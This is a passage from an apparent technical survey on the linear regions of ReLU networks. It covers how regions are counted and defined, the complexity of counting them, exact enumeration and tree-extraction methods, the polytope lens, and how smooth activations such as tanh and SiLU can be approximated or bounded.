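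In *Expressivity Saturation*, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2026) found that fully connected ReLU networks with low-dimensional inputs had markedly fewer regions after training on harder tasks. They made the task harder by adding more randomly labelled points, kept the architecture and training procedure fixed, and counted every region inside a bounded box in two or more dimensions. In the hardest cases, the networks often also failed to form a useful boundary between the classes.

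The failures suggest how to reconcile this with the memorisation experiments, where the number of regions rose with difficulty until the task became too hard and learning broke down. The count may fall because training failed, in which case a low count doesn't show that the network found a simple solution. Random labels are also an extreme kind of difficulty, so the finding may not carry over to hard tasks that have structure.

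Qi and colleagues suggest estimating how large a network a task needs from the number of regions per unit that training produces. At about one region per unit along a line, a function with 1,024 pieces would need roughly 1,000 units. The tent network computes one with 20 units, but training is unlikely to find those weights.

The training objective also affects the number of regions. In *Complexity of Linear Regions in Self-supervised Deep ReLU Networks*, Muthivhi and van Zyl (2026) compared networks trained with labels to self-supervised ones, which learn by giving similar internal representations to altered copies of the same image. Among the self-supervised methods, SimCLR and MoCo also push the representations of different images apart, while SimSiam and BYOL do not. The core networks had about 67,000 parameters for MNIST and 166,000 for Fashion-MNIST. The researchers counted regions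 on a two-dimensional slice through three images from different classes.

| Method | Uses labels | MNIST accuracy | MNIST regions | Fashion-MNIST accuracy | Fashion-MNIST regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Yes | 88.0% | 12,817 | 80.1% | 78,178 |
| Triplet loss | Yes | 85.3% | 7,365 | 82.0% | 41,413 |
| SupCon | Yes | 85.6% | 11,349 | 80.7% | 40,988 |
| SimCLR | No | 83.5% | 4,297 | 75.7% | 8,080 |
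| MoCo | No | 66.4% | 8,731 | 70.9% | 35,996 |
| SimSiam | No | 79.2% | 3,653 | 75.2% | 10,731 |
| BYOL | No | 67.7% | 3,730 | 76.4% | 20,946 |

The self-supervised networks mostly have fewer regions, but they are also less accurate, so it is fairer to compare networks at similar accuracy. On MNIST, SupCon had about 7,200 regions when it reached 83.7% accuracy, while SimCLR had 4,297 at 83.5%. The difference is still real, but much smaller than the nearly tenfold gap between the classifier and SimCLR on Fashion-MNIST.

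Training changed these counts more than it changed Hanin and Rolnick's. The SupCon count rose by 137% on MNIST in the first ten epochs, but that is only a factor of 2.4, far from exponential growth.

In *Region Seeding via Pre-Activation Regularization*, Wei, Qi and Shen (2026) tried to increase the number of regions near the data. Within a region, the distance from an input $x$ to the hyperplane where a unit would switch is $|z(x)|/\|a\|$, where $z(x)$ is now the unit's input including its bias, and $a$ is the gradient of $z$. Pushing $z(x)$ towards zero therefore tends to bring the boundary closer. They prove that, under mild conditions, a neighbourhood crossed by $m$ boundaries contains at least $m + 1$ regions. Their method penalises large values of $|z(x)|$ early in training, then phases out the penalty.

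On a toy problem with 500 random points in a square, exact counting confirmed that the penalty produced more regions, and the networks performed better. On ImageNet-1k, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the penalty improved accuracy early in training, but final accuracy was about the same or slightly higher than without it. The method has a drawback for explanation, because moving boundaries closer to the data makes each exact explanation hold for a smaller range of inputs.

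### Six definitions of a region

To compare such counts, we need to know which definition of a region each one uses. *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* discusses six definitions, which can give different counts even for a tiny network. The paper's example has two inputs and two hidden layers of three units each, and computes $f(x,y) = \max(-y, \min(0,-x))$. The output is 0 where $x \le 0$ and $y \ge 0$, $-x$ where $0 < x < y$, and $-y$ everywhere else.

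| Definition | What counts as one region | Regions in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation region | All inputs with the same activation pattern | 7 |
| Proper activation region | The same, but only if the set is full-dimensional | 5 |
| Convex region | One piece of the smallest possible division into convex polyhedra on which the function is affine | 4 |
| Open connected region | A largest possible open, connected set on which the function is affine | 3 |
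| Closed connected region | The same with closed sets, so areas that touch at a single point can count as one | 3 |
| Affine region | All inputs with the same affine function, connected or not | 3 |

The first hidden layer computes ReLU(x), ReLU(y) and ReLU(−y). The last two are both off only on the line $y = 0$, so each half of that line has its own activation pattern, although it has no area. Leaving out the two halves reduces the count from seven to five. Three of the remaining five regions share the function $-y$ and together form a 225-degree wedge. The wedge is not convex, so it must be split in two if every region has to be convex, which gives four regions in total. Without that requirement, there are three.

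The last three definitions can also give different counts. The function $\text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x-1) + \text{ReLU}(x-2)$ is a bump that is zero to the left of 0 and to the right of 2. These two flat parts count as two connected regions but one affine region. The function $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-y) - \max(0,x-y)$ is zero on two quadrants that meet only at the origin, and these count as two open connected regions but one closed connected region.

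Mixing up the definitions has led to errors. For instance, the paper points out that a 2022 algorithm by Yuan Wang counts open connected regions, although Wang stated the result for closed ones. The choice of definition matters less for randomly weighted networks. *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns* proves that two activation regions almost surely have different gradients if each has at least one unit on in every layer.

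### How hard is it to count?

Computer scientists call an algorithm efficient if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. The class NP contains the yes-or-no problems for which an efficient algorithm can check a proposed solution. A problem is NP-hard if an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for every problem in NP. The class #P (pronounced "sharp P") contains the matching counting problems, which ask how many solutions exist, and #P-hard is defined the same way. Most researchers believe that no efficient algorithm exists for any NP-hard or #P-hard problem.

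For a network with one hidden layer, *The Computational Complexity of Counting Linear Regions in ReLU Neural Networks* gives an efficient way to decide whether there is more than one region, but shows that counting the regions exactly is #P-hard under all six definitions. Zaslavsky's theorem gives the number immediately when the hyperplanes are in general position, so the hard cases are those where they are not. The proof relies on a 1986 result by Nathan Linial about counting the pieces into which hyperplanes divide space. Linial's hyperplanes all pass through the origin and intersect in ways that encode a graph.

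With two hidden layers, deciding whether a network has more than one region is NP-hard under the last four definitions in the table. Under the first two it's easy, because any first-layer unit with a nonzero weight creates a second region. The hardness proof uses satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to $n$ variables makes a logical formula true. A formula can be converted into a network with $n$ inputs whose output is zero except in small cubes around the 0/1 points that satisfy the formula. The network has at least two regions if such a point exists, and otherwise it outputs zero everywhere and has one. An efficient test for a second region would therefore solve every satisfiability problem efficiently.

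The same construction shows that it is hard to tell whether two such networks compute the same function. So even when a network's explanation is as simple as "the output is always zero", there may be no efficient general method to discover it.

Even approximate counting is hard for networks with three or more hidden layers, because it is NP-hard to distinguish a network with one region from a network with at least $2^n + 1$. For networks with one hidden layer, it is not known whether an efficient algorithm can give a reasonable approximation.

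These worst-case results rule out a method that is fast on every network, unless the standard conjectures are false. But the networks in the proofs are built to encode logic puzzles, so an algorithm could still work well on trained networks that don't have too many regions to list.

### Listing regions exactly

The simplest exact method tests all $2^N$ activation patterns, which for 96 units means 8 × 10²⁸ tests. Practical methods visit only the patterns that occur and restrict the search to a line, a slice or a bounded part of the input space.

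Regions are easiest to count along a line, where the number of inputs to the network barely affects the difficulty. The algorithm of Qi and colleagues starts with the whole segment as one interval and processes the network layer by layer. On each interval, every unit's input is an affine function of position, so it crosses zero at most once, and the algorithm splits the interval at each crossing.

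For two-dimensional slices, Humayun, Balestriero and colleagues (2023), in *SplineCam*, developed a fast method that works as follows:

1. Choose a polygon on a plane through the input space, for example one containing three images.
2. Find the line along which each first-layer unit switches within the polygon. Compute every point where these lines cross each other or the polygon's edges.
3. Join neighbouring points along each line, which turns the picture into a network of points and edges. The faces of this network are the first layer's regions.
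4. Find the faces by starting at an outer edge and searching for the shortest path back to its starting point. Each inner edge belongs to two faces, so the search uses it once in each direction.
5. Compute the affine map of each face. Use it to find the lines along which the second layer's units switch inside that face, and divide the face in the same way. Repeat for every later layer.

In the final regions, the line where a two-class network's output is zero gives the exact decision boundary.

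Humayun and colleagues report that SplineCam found 132,000 regions in 134 seconds, or roughly 1,000 a second, for a randomly initialised network with 8,002 inputs and one hidden layer of 1,000 units. On VGG16, a trained image classifier with 138 million parameters, it took about seven minutes to find 1,000 regions, or roughly 2.4 a second. SplineCam works on large networks only because it leaves out every region that the chosen slice of the input space misses.

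Wei and colleagues' software, AffineLens, works in the full input space. The user supplies a bounded polyhedron, such as a range for each input, and a starting point inside it. AffineLens then uses linear programs, which find the largest or smallest value of a linear function subject to linear inequalities. Standard software solves them quickly, even with many variables.

AffineLens first finds which of the first layer's hyperplanes cross the starting polyhedron. It identifies the region that contains the starting point and stores the centre of the largest ball that fits inside that region as a representative. Next it checks each face of the region with a linear program, crosses to the neighbour on the other side, and adds that neighbour to a queue if it is new. This breadth-first search ends when the queue is empty. AffineLens then repeats the search inside every region it found, using the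 second layer's hyperplanes, and continues to the last layer. The result is a complete list of regions within the polyhedron, each with a point inside it.

The search visits only regions that exist, but it has to visit all of them. At a million regions a second, listing 8 × 10²⁸ regions would take about 2.5 quadrillion years. Full-dimensional enumeration is therefore practical for networks with few inputs, or within a box around a single image if the box is small enough that only a handful of units switch inside it.

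## How can an explanation be usable when there are too many regions?

A single prediction can be explained without listing the regions. Running the network on an input shows which units are on, and this activation pattern determines the affine map for the region containing that input. Automatic differentiation then computes the map's weights for one output in a single backward pass, which takes about as much computation as a few ordinary predictions. A classifier with ten classes needs ten such passes, however many regions it has.

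*Exact and Consistent Interpretation of Piecewise Linear Models Hidden behind APIs* (Cong, Chu and colleagues, 2019) shows how to recover the map without the network's weights, using only its predictions. Within a region, the logarithm of the ratio between two class probabilities is an affine function of the $d$ inputs, so it has $d$ weights and one constant. Predictions at $d+1$ points in the region give enough equations to find them all. The paper's method, OpenAPI, uses more equations than unknowns. If the sampled points lie in more than one region, the equations almost surely have no common solution, so a solution that satisfies them all is correct with probability 1. For a 28-by-28-pixel image, this takes at least 786 predictions.

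### How far one explanation reaches

The map is exact only inside its region. The distance from an input $x$ to the hyperplane where a unit would switch is $|z(x)|/\|a\|$, where $z$ is the unit's input and $a$ is the gradient of $z$ at $x$. The smallest of these distances over all hidden units is the distance to the region's border. The formula is exact for deeper units too, because their borders bend only where another unit switches and so are flat inside the region.

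In the earlier network with hidden units $\text{ReLU}(x_1+x_2-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x_1-x_2)$, the two units receive 0.8 and 0.2 at the input (1, 0.8). Both gradients have length $\sqrt2$, so the distances to the boundaries where the units switch off are about 0.57 and 0.14. The weights (1, 3) therefore hold for any change smaller than 0.14. They hold for much larger changes in some directions. For example, $x_2$ can fall by 0.8 before the first unit switches off, though it can rise by only 0.2 before the second does.

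Cong and colleagues point out that no single radius is safe for every input, because an input can lie arbitrarily close to a border. Hanin and Rolnick found that the typical distance to a border is inversely proportional to the number of units, so most inputs to a large network lie close to one. A region may then contain only one example from the data set, and its map explains that example correctly but applies to no others.

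One response is to train networks to have larger regions, as Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola proposed in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019). They penalise every unit whose input $z$ lies between −1 and 1 at a training example, because pushing away only the nearest border gives a training signal to one unit at a time and works poorly. They also penalise large gradients. Doubling a unit's weights and bias doubles both $z$ and its gradient but doesn't move the border, so training could otherwise reduce the first penalty without enlarging the region.

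More recent work, such as the region-seeding penalty of Wei, Qi and Shen, has done the opposite of enlarging regions. Enlarging them also has to be done during training, so it can't help with a network already in use, and it guarantees nothing about inputs far from the training examples.

### Building only what the data visit

RENTT, the method behind the decision trees of Monke and colleagues, leaves the regions as they are but stores only those that contain training data. OpenBox does this too, but RENTT arranges the regions in a tree. In the complete tree, each level tests whether one hidden unit is on, and each leaf holds an affine map. With $N$ ReLU units that would mean $2^N$ leaves, many of them for patterns that no input can produce. RENTT avoids building them:

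1. Run the training examples through the first layer and record which activation patterns occur.
2. For each of these patterns, compute the matrix that takes the original input directly to the next layer, and store it in a new node.
3. Repeat for each later layer, extending only the partial patterns that some example has reached.
4. Store the finished affine map at the end of each path.

The tree can't have more leaves than there are training examples, however many units the network has. Monke and colleagues compared RENTT with an earlier exact method, ECDT, on three small tabular datasets, fitted a power law to the results, and extrapolated to a network of 10,000 hidden units.

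| | RENTT | ECDT |
|---|---|---|
| Runtime grows as units to the power | 1.3 to 1.5 | 18.9 to 19.0 |
| Memory grows as units to the power | 1.7 to 1.9 | 8.6 to 8.7 |
| Extrapolated runtime, 10,000 units | 3 to 30 minutes | about $6 \times 10^{49}$ years |
| Extrapolated memory, 10,000 units | 31 to 630 GB | $2$ to $4 \times 10^{23}$ GB |

Doubling the number of units therefore multiplies RENTT's runtime by less than 3 and ECDT's by about half a million. The extrapolated figures are much less certain than the measured ones. On a machine with 96 GB of memory, ECDT ran out of resources on fairly small networks. The data sets were tiny. Iris, for example, describes only 150 flowers, so its tree can have at most 150 leaves. A large image collection could produce far more leaves, and Monke and colleagues expect that image tasks may still be too demanding.

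On stored patterns, the tree's outputs match the network's up to rounding error. But if a new input has a pattern that no training example had, the tree has no leaf for it. The user can add the missing path, but needs the original network to find the pattern and compute its map. The tree is therefore exact only on the regions visited so far. If almost every input has its own pattern, as Cheng and colleagues warn, almost every new input will need a new path, and the tree will be little more than a record of past predictions.

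Missing leaves may also have affected one of the experiments. Monke and colleagues applied LIME, SHAP and BreakDown to both the network and its tree. Each method should explain both the same way, since they are supposed to compute the same function. Yet BreakDown's results differed by 226% on Iris, 225% on a wine-quality task and 278% on a car-evaluation task. Monke and colleagues suspect that the methods work poorly near sharp class boundaries, or that very small average contributions inflate the percentages. Missing leaves are another possible cause, because all three methods query the model at altered inputs, some of which may fall in regions that the tree lacks.

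RENTT describes a whole network by averaging the weights over all visited regions, counting each region once however many examples it holds. In the two-unit network above, the four regions have weights of 1, 2, −1 and 0 for $x_1$ and 3, 2, 1 and 0 for $x_2$, so the averages are 0.5 and 1.5. No region has that pair of weights. For the absolute value of a single number, the slopes −1 and +1 average to zero, although the input completely determines the output. RENTT also averages the absolute sizes of the contributions, which prevents this cancellation but hides changes in the direction of the effect.

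For small enough networks, a tree can cover every possible input. In *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers to Decision Tree Controllers*, Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) build such trees from networks that choose among a few actions, such as which way to push a cart. Their algorithm adds a test for a unit only if inputs that reach that point in the tree can fall on both sides of the test. In the earlier example, where one unit is on above 0 and another is on above 1, the tree therefore needs three leaves instead of four. Once each hidden unit is fixed on or off, the algorithm compares the output scores and stores the winning action.

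Chang and colleagues prove that the number of nodes in the tree grows polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer. This fits the earlier region counts, where the number of inputs sets the exponent. They tested the method on balancing a pole on a cart, which has four inputs, and driving a car out of a valley, which has two. Software that checks the controller's behaviour ran up to 21 times faster on the tree for the car and twice as fast for the pole. The same approach would not work for an image classifier with hundreds of inputs.

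### Merging regions

A list of visited regions can still be too long to read. Regions with the same affine map can merge without any loss, but in general merging costs accuracy, and the cost is easy to calculate for two neighbours. Suppose that they differ in a single unit, which receives $a \cdot x + c$ and whose output reaches the network's output with total weight $u$. Then their maps differ by exactly

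$$u\,(a \cdot x + c).$$

This is zero on the border and grows in proportion to the distance from it. In the two-unit network, the second unit receives $x_1 - x_2$ and enters the output with weight −1, which is why the old map was off by 0.2 at (1, 1.2). Merging causes little error if $u$ is small or the data lie close to the border.

*Unwrapping the Black Box of Deep ReLU Networks* (Sudjianto et al., 2020) describes a method that treats the network as a collection of local linear models, one for each visited region, and identifies regions with too little data to support a reliable model. Merging and pruning then shorten the list. The simplified model no longer explains the original network exactly, so its users need to check how often the two disagree. If the simplified model predicts new data as well as the network does, replacing the network with it may be better than treating it as an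 explanation.

### Grouping regions by activation pattern

*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) groups regions to find out what they mean. Researchers often find that a single unit responds to unrelated things, such as one in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to both dog noses and metal poles. A common alternative is to look for meaning in directions, which are weighted combinations of units. But the meaning of a direction can depend on how far the activations extend along it. When Black and colleagues scaled up the hidden activations for a picture of a cougar, without changing their direction, the network's answer became "cheetah".

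The polytope lens divides a hidden layer's activations into linear regions, using the units in later layers. Black and colleagues write each region's activation pattern as a string of ones and zeros, called a spline code. They argue that if two codes differ in only a few places, the regions' affine maps are usually similar, as long as no weights are unusually large. By the formula above, the maps of neighbouring regions differ by the contribution of one unit, which can be large. In the tent network, switching one unit can change the slope from +1,024 to −1,024.

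Black and colleagues used the polytope lens to make three predictions, which they tested on InceptionV1 and the small language model GPT2-small. The first was that a direction with several meanings passes through several groups of regions that each have a single meaning. They grouped similar activations with a clustering algorithm and found that most clusters had one recognisable meaning, such as a type of animal, strings of DNA or an emotional state. Clustering the spline codes also worked. In the language model, one cluster from the early layers contained "http" and "https", and one from a later layer contained different terms for patients in medical trials.

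Codes suffice even though they omit the sizes of the activations. Each code still confines the activations to a small part of the space, because it stands for a set of linear inequalities. This geometry is only approximate for GPT2-small, which uses GELU, a smooth activation function. Its codes record the signs of the units' inputs but do not mark out regions with exact affine maps.

The second prediction was that more region borders lie between activations with different meanings than between activations with similar meanings. Black and colleagues divided the number of differing code positions by the distance between the activations, because images of different classes also tend to have activations that are further apart. In the trained InceptionV1, this density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. An untrained network did not show this difference.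 The effect was statistically clear but small, and it grew in layers closer to the output.

The third prediction, that the network's answer changes where borders are dense, had mixed results. When Black and colleagues scaled an activation down towards zero, it passed through a dense shell of borders about halfway. Random directions showed the same shell, but untrained networks did not. Contrary to the prediction, scaling activations up changed the predicted class many times in areas with few borders. This can happen because two class scores can cross within a single region.

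### Are regions the wrong unit of meaning?

The clusters are weaker evidence for the polytope lens than they may seem. Any useful network is likely to give similar activations to inputs with similar meanings, so clusters should appear whether or not region borders matter. A harder test would take one direction with several meanings and check whether region borders split the values along it into groups that each have a single meaning.

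One result even favours directions. Black and colleagues used matrix factorisation to extract 64 directions from a layer of GPT2-small and compared them with the clusters of codes. Most of the directions had a single meaning, even though they ran through many regions. They conclude that some directions keep their meaning across all the regions of a layer. For those directions, the borders between regions add little to the explanation.

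Critics have also objected that transformers, the networks behind modern language models, rescale their activations before passing them to each layer. Rescaling preserves an activation's direction but can move it into another region, so the critics expect training to favour encoding meaning in directions. Defenders of the polytope lens find this plausible, but reply that directions and regions can both matter. For example, if every border passes through the origin, each region is a cone, and rescaling never moves an activation out of it. They add that an explanation must still account for the layers' nonlinearity. The critics answer that explanations in terms of directions already do this, by describing how each nonlinear layer turns one set of meaningful directions into another.

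Meanings are harder to combine when they are represented by regions instead of directions. Adding a "sunny day" direction to the activations for a photo of a duck should give something close to a duck on a sunny day, but there is no obvious way to add two regions. One suggestion is to find units that sunny pictures tend to switch on, then switch them on for the duck. This could fail if those units also help represent other things. Black and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet break a region's meaning into independent parts, and they are unsure whether the polytope lens is worth its added complexity.

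The broadest objection is that the exact shapes of regions are mostly noise. Suppose we approximate a sine curve by joining random points on it with straight lines. The length of each line depends mainly on where the points fell and reveals almost nothing about the sine function. The borders of a network's regions similarly depend on its random starting weights and the order of its training examples. On this view, only averages are informative. Good approximations need more pieces where a curve bends sharply, so the density of regions indicates roughly how curved the function is.

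This is a good reason not to search for a concept in each region. The affine map at a given input is still exact, because the network applies the map's weights to that input even if accidents of training produced them. But if retraining from a different random start would change those weights substantially, they are a poor guide to the data.

### Grouping by answer instead

In *Laguerre Geometry for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Ma and Wolfinger (2026) argue that counting regions is not enough to make a model interpretable. They start from the model's possible answers, which are far fewer than its regions. A language model's last layer uses a hidden vector $h$ to give each token $j$ (a word or part of a word) the score $W_j \cdot h + b_j$. The hidden vectors for which a given token scores highest form a convex polyhedron, or cell, so there is at most one cell per token.

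These cells form a Laguerre–Voronoi diagram, which gives each token a centre and a weight, and assigns every point to the token with the smallest squared distance minus weight. With centre $W_j/2$ and weight $b_j + \|W_j\|^2/4$, this quantity is

$$\left\|h - \tfrac12 W_j\right\|^2 - b_j - \tfrac14\|W_j\|^2 = \|h\|^2 - (W_j \cdot h + b_j).$$

Since $\|h\|^2$ is the same for every token, the token with the highest score has the smallest value. Ma and Wolfinger define a concept as one cell and a category as a union of cells, so the category "pet" includes the cells for "dog", "cat" and "bird". A flat boundary can always separate two concepts. It may not exist for two categories, but a linear program can check whether it does.

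This grouping is exact for the last layer, whatever kind of network produces $h$. But a cell identifies only the token that the model will predict next, and not what else the model represents at that point. After the words "the dog", for example, the final hidden vector might lie in the cell for "barked", even though the model also needs to represent the dog. The grouping also doesn't explain how the earlier layers moved the vector into that cell.

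### A short exact description that nobody can read

An exact description of the whole network can be short if it doesn't list regions. The network's own weights and biases are one such description. The ten-layer tent network, for example, has 1,024 pieces but only 61 parameters. Preto and Finger (2026), in *A Polynomial-Size Logical Twin for Neural Networks*, show that a description in formal logic can also be short. They translate a network into formulas of Łukasiewicz logic, where statements can have any truth value from 0 to 1. "Not $p$" has the value $1 - p$, and one form of "$p$ or $q$" has the value $\min(1, p+q)$. The minimum has a kink, so formulas built from these operations can represent piecewise-affine functions.

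Ordinary formulas in this logic give only whole-number weights. To represent fractions, Preto and Finger add extra variables and formulas that must be true. For $x/3$, they introduce a variable $Z$ and require $\min(1, Z+Z+Z) = x$. If $x = 1$, any $Z$ of at least 1/3 would satisfy this, so they also require $Z \le 1/3$.

Truth values lie between 0 and 1, but a hidden unit's output can exceed 1, so the translation first rescales the network. When all inputs lie between 0 and 1, a unit's largest possible value $M$ is its bias plus the sum of its positive weights, or zero if that total is negative. Dividing the unit's weights and bias by $M$ keeps its output between 0 and 1, and multiplying the next layer's matching weights by $M$ cancels the change. For example, $\text{ReLU}(\tfrac43 x_1 - x_2)$ has $M = \tfrac43$, so it becomes a unit that computes $x_1 - \tfrac34 x_2$, limited to values between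 0 and 1, and any weight on its output is multiplied by $\tfrac43$.

Each rescaled unit then gets its own small set of formulas, and linking formulas connect its output to the next layer. Earlier methods either listed regions or replaced each unit with several others, and in both cases the result could grow exponentially. The new translation keeps the number of units the same, so its running time and the total length of its formulas grow only polynomially with the length of the network's description. In tests on random networks with up to 500 hidden units, the translation took less than five seconds on average.

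Preto and Finger prove this guarantee for ReLU networks with rational weights, inputs between 0 and 1, and a final step that clips the output to the same range. Their software approximates the rescaled weights with fractions of limited size, so its formulas may describe a very slightly different network. The guarantee also covers only the size of the formulas, and Preto and Finger acknowledge that people may be unable to interpret them, especially long ones. The translation produces a set of formulas for each unit, so a network of 500 units becomes 500 linked sets of formulas, which will hardly be easier to understand than the original units.

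The formulas are mainly useful for automated checking. A solver can use them to look for an input that produces a forbidden output, or to prove that small changes to an input never alter the decision. Checking a network's behavior across all its regions can still take a very long time, even with a polynomial-size formula, because deciding whether a Łukasiewicz formula can be fully true is NP-complete.

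## What happens when the activation function is smooth?

A network built from smooth activation functions normally has no linear regions at all. One weight vector and one constant can still match its output at a point, or along a thin surface of inputs, but never throughout a full-dimensional set, however small. This affects most modern language models, and the usual smooth choices are:

- the sigmoid, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$
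- tanh, which equals $2\sigma(2z) - 1$
- Swish, $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$, also called SiLU when $\beta = 1$
- GELU, $z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$

### Why no linear region survives

All four functions are analytic, meaning that each equals a convergent power series near every point. The exponential function is analytic, and adding, multiplying, composing or integrating analytic functions gives another analytic function, as does dividing by one that is never zero. A network of affine layers and these activation functions is therefore an analytic function of its input.

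Suppose the network's output $f$ equals $a \cdot x + c$ on some open set. Then $g(x) = f(x) - a \cdot x - c$ is analytic and is zero on that set. Take a point $x_0$ in the set and any other input $x_1$, and consider $g$ along the straight line from $x_0$ to $x_1$. It is zero near $x_0$. If it were not zero all the way to $x_1$, there would be a last point $T$ up to which it was zero. By continuity, all its derivatives along the line would be zero at $T$, so every coefficient of its power series around $T$ would be zero, and $g$ would stay zero a little beyond $T$. This contradicts the choice of $T$, so $g(x_1) = 0$. Since $x_1$ was arbitrary, $f$ is affine everywhere. So a network that isn't affine everywhere isn't affine on any open set.

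This argument needs the activation function to be analytic, which is a stronger condition than having derivatives of every order. The function that equals $e^{-1/z}$ for positive $z$ and zero otherwise has derivatives of every order, yet it is constant for all $z \le 0$. ELU, which is $z$ for positive inputs and $e^z - 1$ for negative ones, has a continuous slope but isn't analytic at zero. A network of ELU units is exactly affine wherever every unit receives a positive input.

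### Approximating the curve with straight pieces

The obvious remedy is to replace the curve with short line segments, as Balestriero and Baraniuk do to extend their spline theory to sigmoid and tanh. The question is how many segments this requires.

Let $L$ be the line that meets $f$ at both ends of an interval $[a,b]$ of length $h$, and let $e = f - L$ be the error. Fix a point $x$ inside the interval and consider

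$$g(t) = e(t) - e(x)\,\frac{(t-a)(t-b)}{(x-a)(x-b)} .$$

This function is zero at $a$, $x$ and $b$. Its slope must then be zero at two points in between, and its second derivative at some point $\xi$. Since $L'' = 0$, setting $g''(\xi) = 0$ gives $e(x) = \tfrac12 f''(\xi)(x-a)(x-b)$. The product $|(x-a)(x-b)|$ is largest in the middle, where it is $h^2/4$, so

$$|f(x) - L(x)| \;\le\; \frac{h^2}{8}\,\max|f''| .$$

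The second derivative of tanh is $-2\tanh(z)\,(1-\tanh^2 z)$, which never exceeds $4/(3\sqrt3) \approx 0.77$ in absolute value. A linear piece can therefore be about 0.102 wide and stay within 0.001 of tanh, so 79 equal pieces cover the interval from −4 to 4. Outside the interval, tanh is within 0.0007 of 1 or −1, so one flat piece on each side is enough. Using shorter pieces where the curve bends most would reduce the number to about 40.

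If ten tanh units are each approximated with 80 linear pieces, there are $80^{10}$, or about $10^{19}$, possible activation patterns, compared with $2^{10}$ for ten ReLU units. Not all of these can occur when the network has few inputs, but even with two inputs, the maximum number of regions rises from 56 with ReLU to 281,636 with the approximated tanh. Monke and colleagues conclude that this growth makes it infeasible to turn such an approximation into a decision tree.

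The approximate weights are also less accurate than the approximate outputs. The slope of a piece can differ from the slope of the curve by up to $\tfrac12 h \max|f''|$, which is nearly 0.04 for pieces of width 0.1. An approximation whose predictions closely match the original network's can therefore give noticeably wrong explanations.

Errors also build up through the layers. Suppose that each unit's approximation is off by at most $\varepsilon$, and that the absolute weights into any unit sum to at most $S$. The slope of tanh is never more than 1, so it doesn't amplify errors in its input. If the outputs of one layer are off by at most $\delta$, those of the next are off by at most $S\delta + \varepsilon$. After $L$ layers this adds up to

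$$\varepsilon\,(1 + S + S^2 + \dots + S^{L-1}) .$$

With $S = 2$, ten layers and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the bound is 1.023, which is useless for outputs between −1 and 1. To guarantee a total error of at most 0.001, each unit would need about 2,500 equal pieces between −4 and 4, and additional pieces outside that interval, where two flat ones would no longer be accurate enough. Real errors partly cancel, so the typical error is much smaller, but the guarantee has to cover the worst case.

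### Guaranteed upper and lower lines

Verification methods prove that a network behaves correctly for every input in some set. CROWN, a verification method published in 2018, replaces each activation function with two lines, one never above the curve and one never below it. The lines only need to hold over the range of values the unit can receive, which CROWN calculates layer by layer from the allowed inputs.

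For example, suppose that a tanh unit receives values between 0 and 1. The curve bends downwards there, so it lies above the line joining its endpoints and below any of its tangents. With slightly cautious rounding,

$$0.761z \;\le\; \tanh z \;\le\; 0.787z + 0.069 .$$

If the output is $y = 2\tanh z_1 - \tanh z_2$, with both inputs in this range, an upper bound on $y$ uses the upper line for the first unit and the lower line for the second, because the second has a negative weight. A lower bound does the reverse:

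$$1.522z_1 - 0.787z_2 - 0.069 \;\le\; y \;\le\; 1.574z_1 - 0.761z_2 + 0.138 .$$

When $z_1 = z_2 = 0.5$, the bounds are about 0.30 and 0.54, and the true output is 0.46. In a deep network, applying the same substitution backwards from the output to the input gives two affine functions that bound the network's output from below and above throughout a box of inputs.

Linear bounds give a guaranteed interval for the output instead of an exact value, and they do not require counting pieces. The interval widens as the box of inputs grows and usually as the network gets deeper. If a ReLU unit cannot switch within the box, its two bounding lines coincide, so inside a single linear region the bounds reduce to the exact explanation, but for a tanh unit some gap always remains. The bounding lines limit only the output, so their weights do not measure sensitivity. For example, between 0 and 1 the slope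 of tanh falls from 1 to 0.42, while the two bounding lines have slopes near 0.77.

### Soft regions

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018), in *From Hard to Soft*, keep the idea of a region but let an input belong to several regions at once. They start from a unit that takes the largest of several affine functions $a_r \cdot x + b_r$. Such a unit makes a hard choice, giving one function a weight of 1 and the others 0. They then model the input as random, with each region producing a bell-shaped cloud of points, and replace the hard choice by the probability that the input came from each region:

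$$p_r(x) = \frac{e^{a_r \cdot x + b_r}}{\sum_s e^{a_s \cdot x + b_s}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_r p_r(x)\,(a_r \cdot x + b_r) .$$

A ReLU unit outputs the larger of 0 and $z$. A soft version averages the two using softmax weights. The weight on $z$ is $e^z/(1+e^z) = \sigma(z)$, so the output is $z\,\sigma(z)$, which is SiLU. Swish, $z\,\sigma(\beta z)$, adds a parameter $\beta$ that controls how sharply the weights change with $z$. As $\beta$ grows, Swish approaches ReLU, and at $\beta = 0$ the two functions get equal weight and the unit is linear. A sigmoid unit outputs the weight $\sigma(z)$ itself, without multiplying it by an affine function. Rescaling and shifting the sigmoid gives tanh.

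The probability that a unit is on shows how close the input is to the unit's boundary, which a hard activation pattern does not. At $z = 5$, a SiLU unit has a 99.3% probability of being on, and its output is within 0.034 of ReLU's. The two functions differ by at most 0.28, at $z \approx \pm1.28$. Black and colleagues suggest that "soft" polytopes of this kind could extend their polytope lens to GELU and Swish.

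What remains of an exact explanation is an identity at a single input. In a network of Swish units, replace the ones and zeros in each mask $D_l$ by the gate values $\sigma(\beta z)$, and the formula for the region's affine map still gives the exact output. But the masks now change with every input, so the weights generally hold at only that input. (Treating them as constants anyway is called freezing, which a later section examines.)

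Exactness at one point is a weak requirement, because many affine functions satisfy it. At $z = 2$, SiLU outputs 1.76, which equals both $0.88z$, where the weight is the gate value, and $1.09z - 0.42$, which is the tangent. For ReLU these two functions are the same, but for SiLU their slopes can have opposite signs. At $z = -2$ the gate value is 0.12 and the slope of the tangent is −0.09, so a small increase in $z$ lowers the output even though the gate value is positive.

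### Gated units multiply two functions of the input

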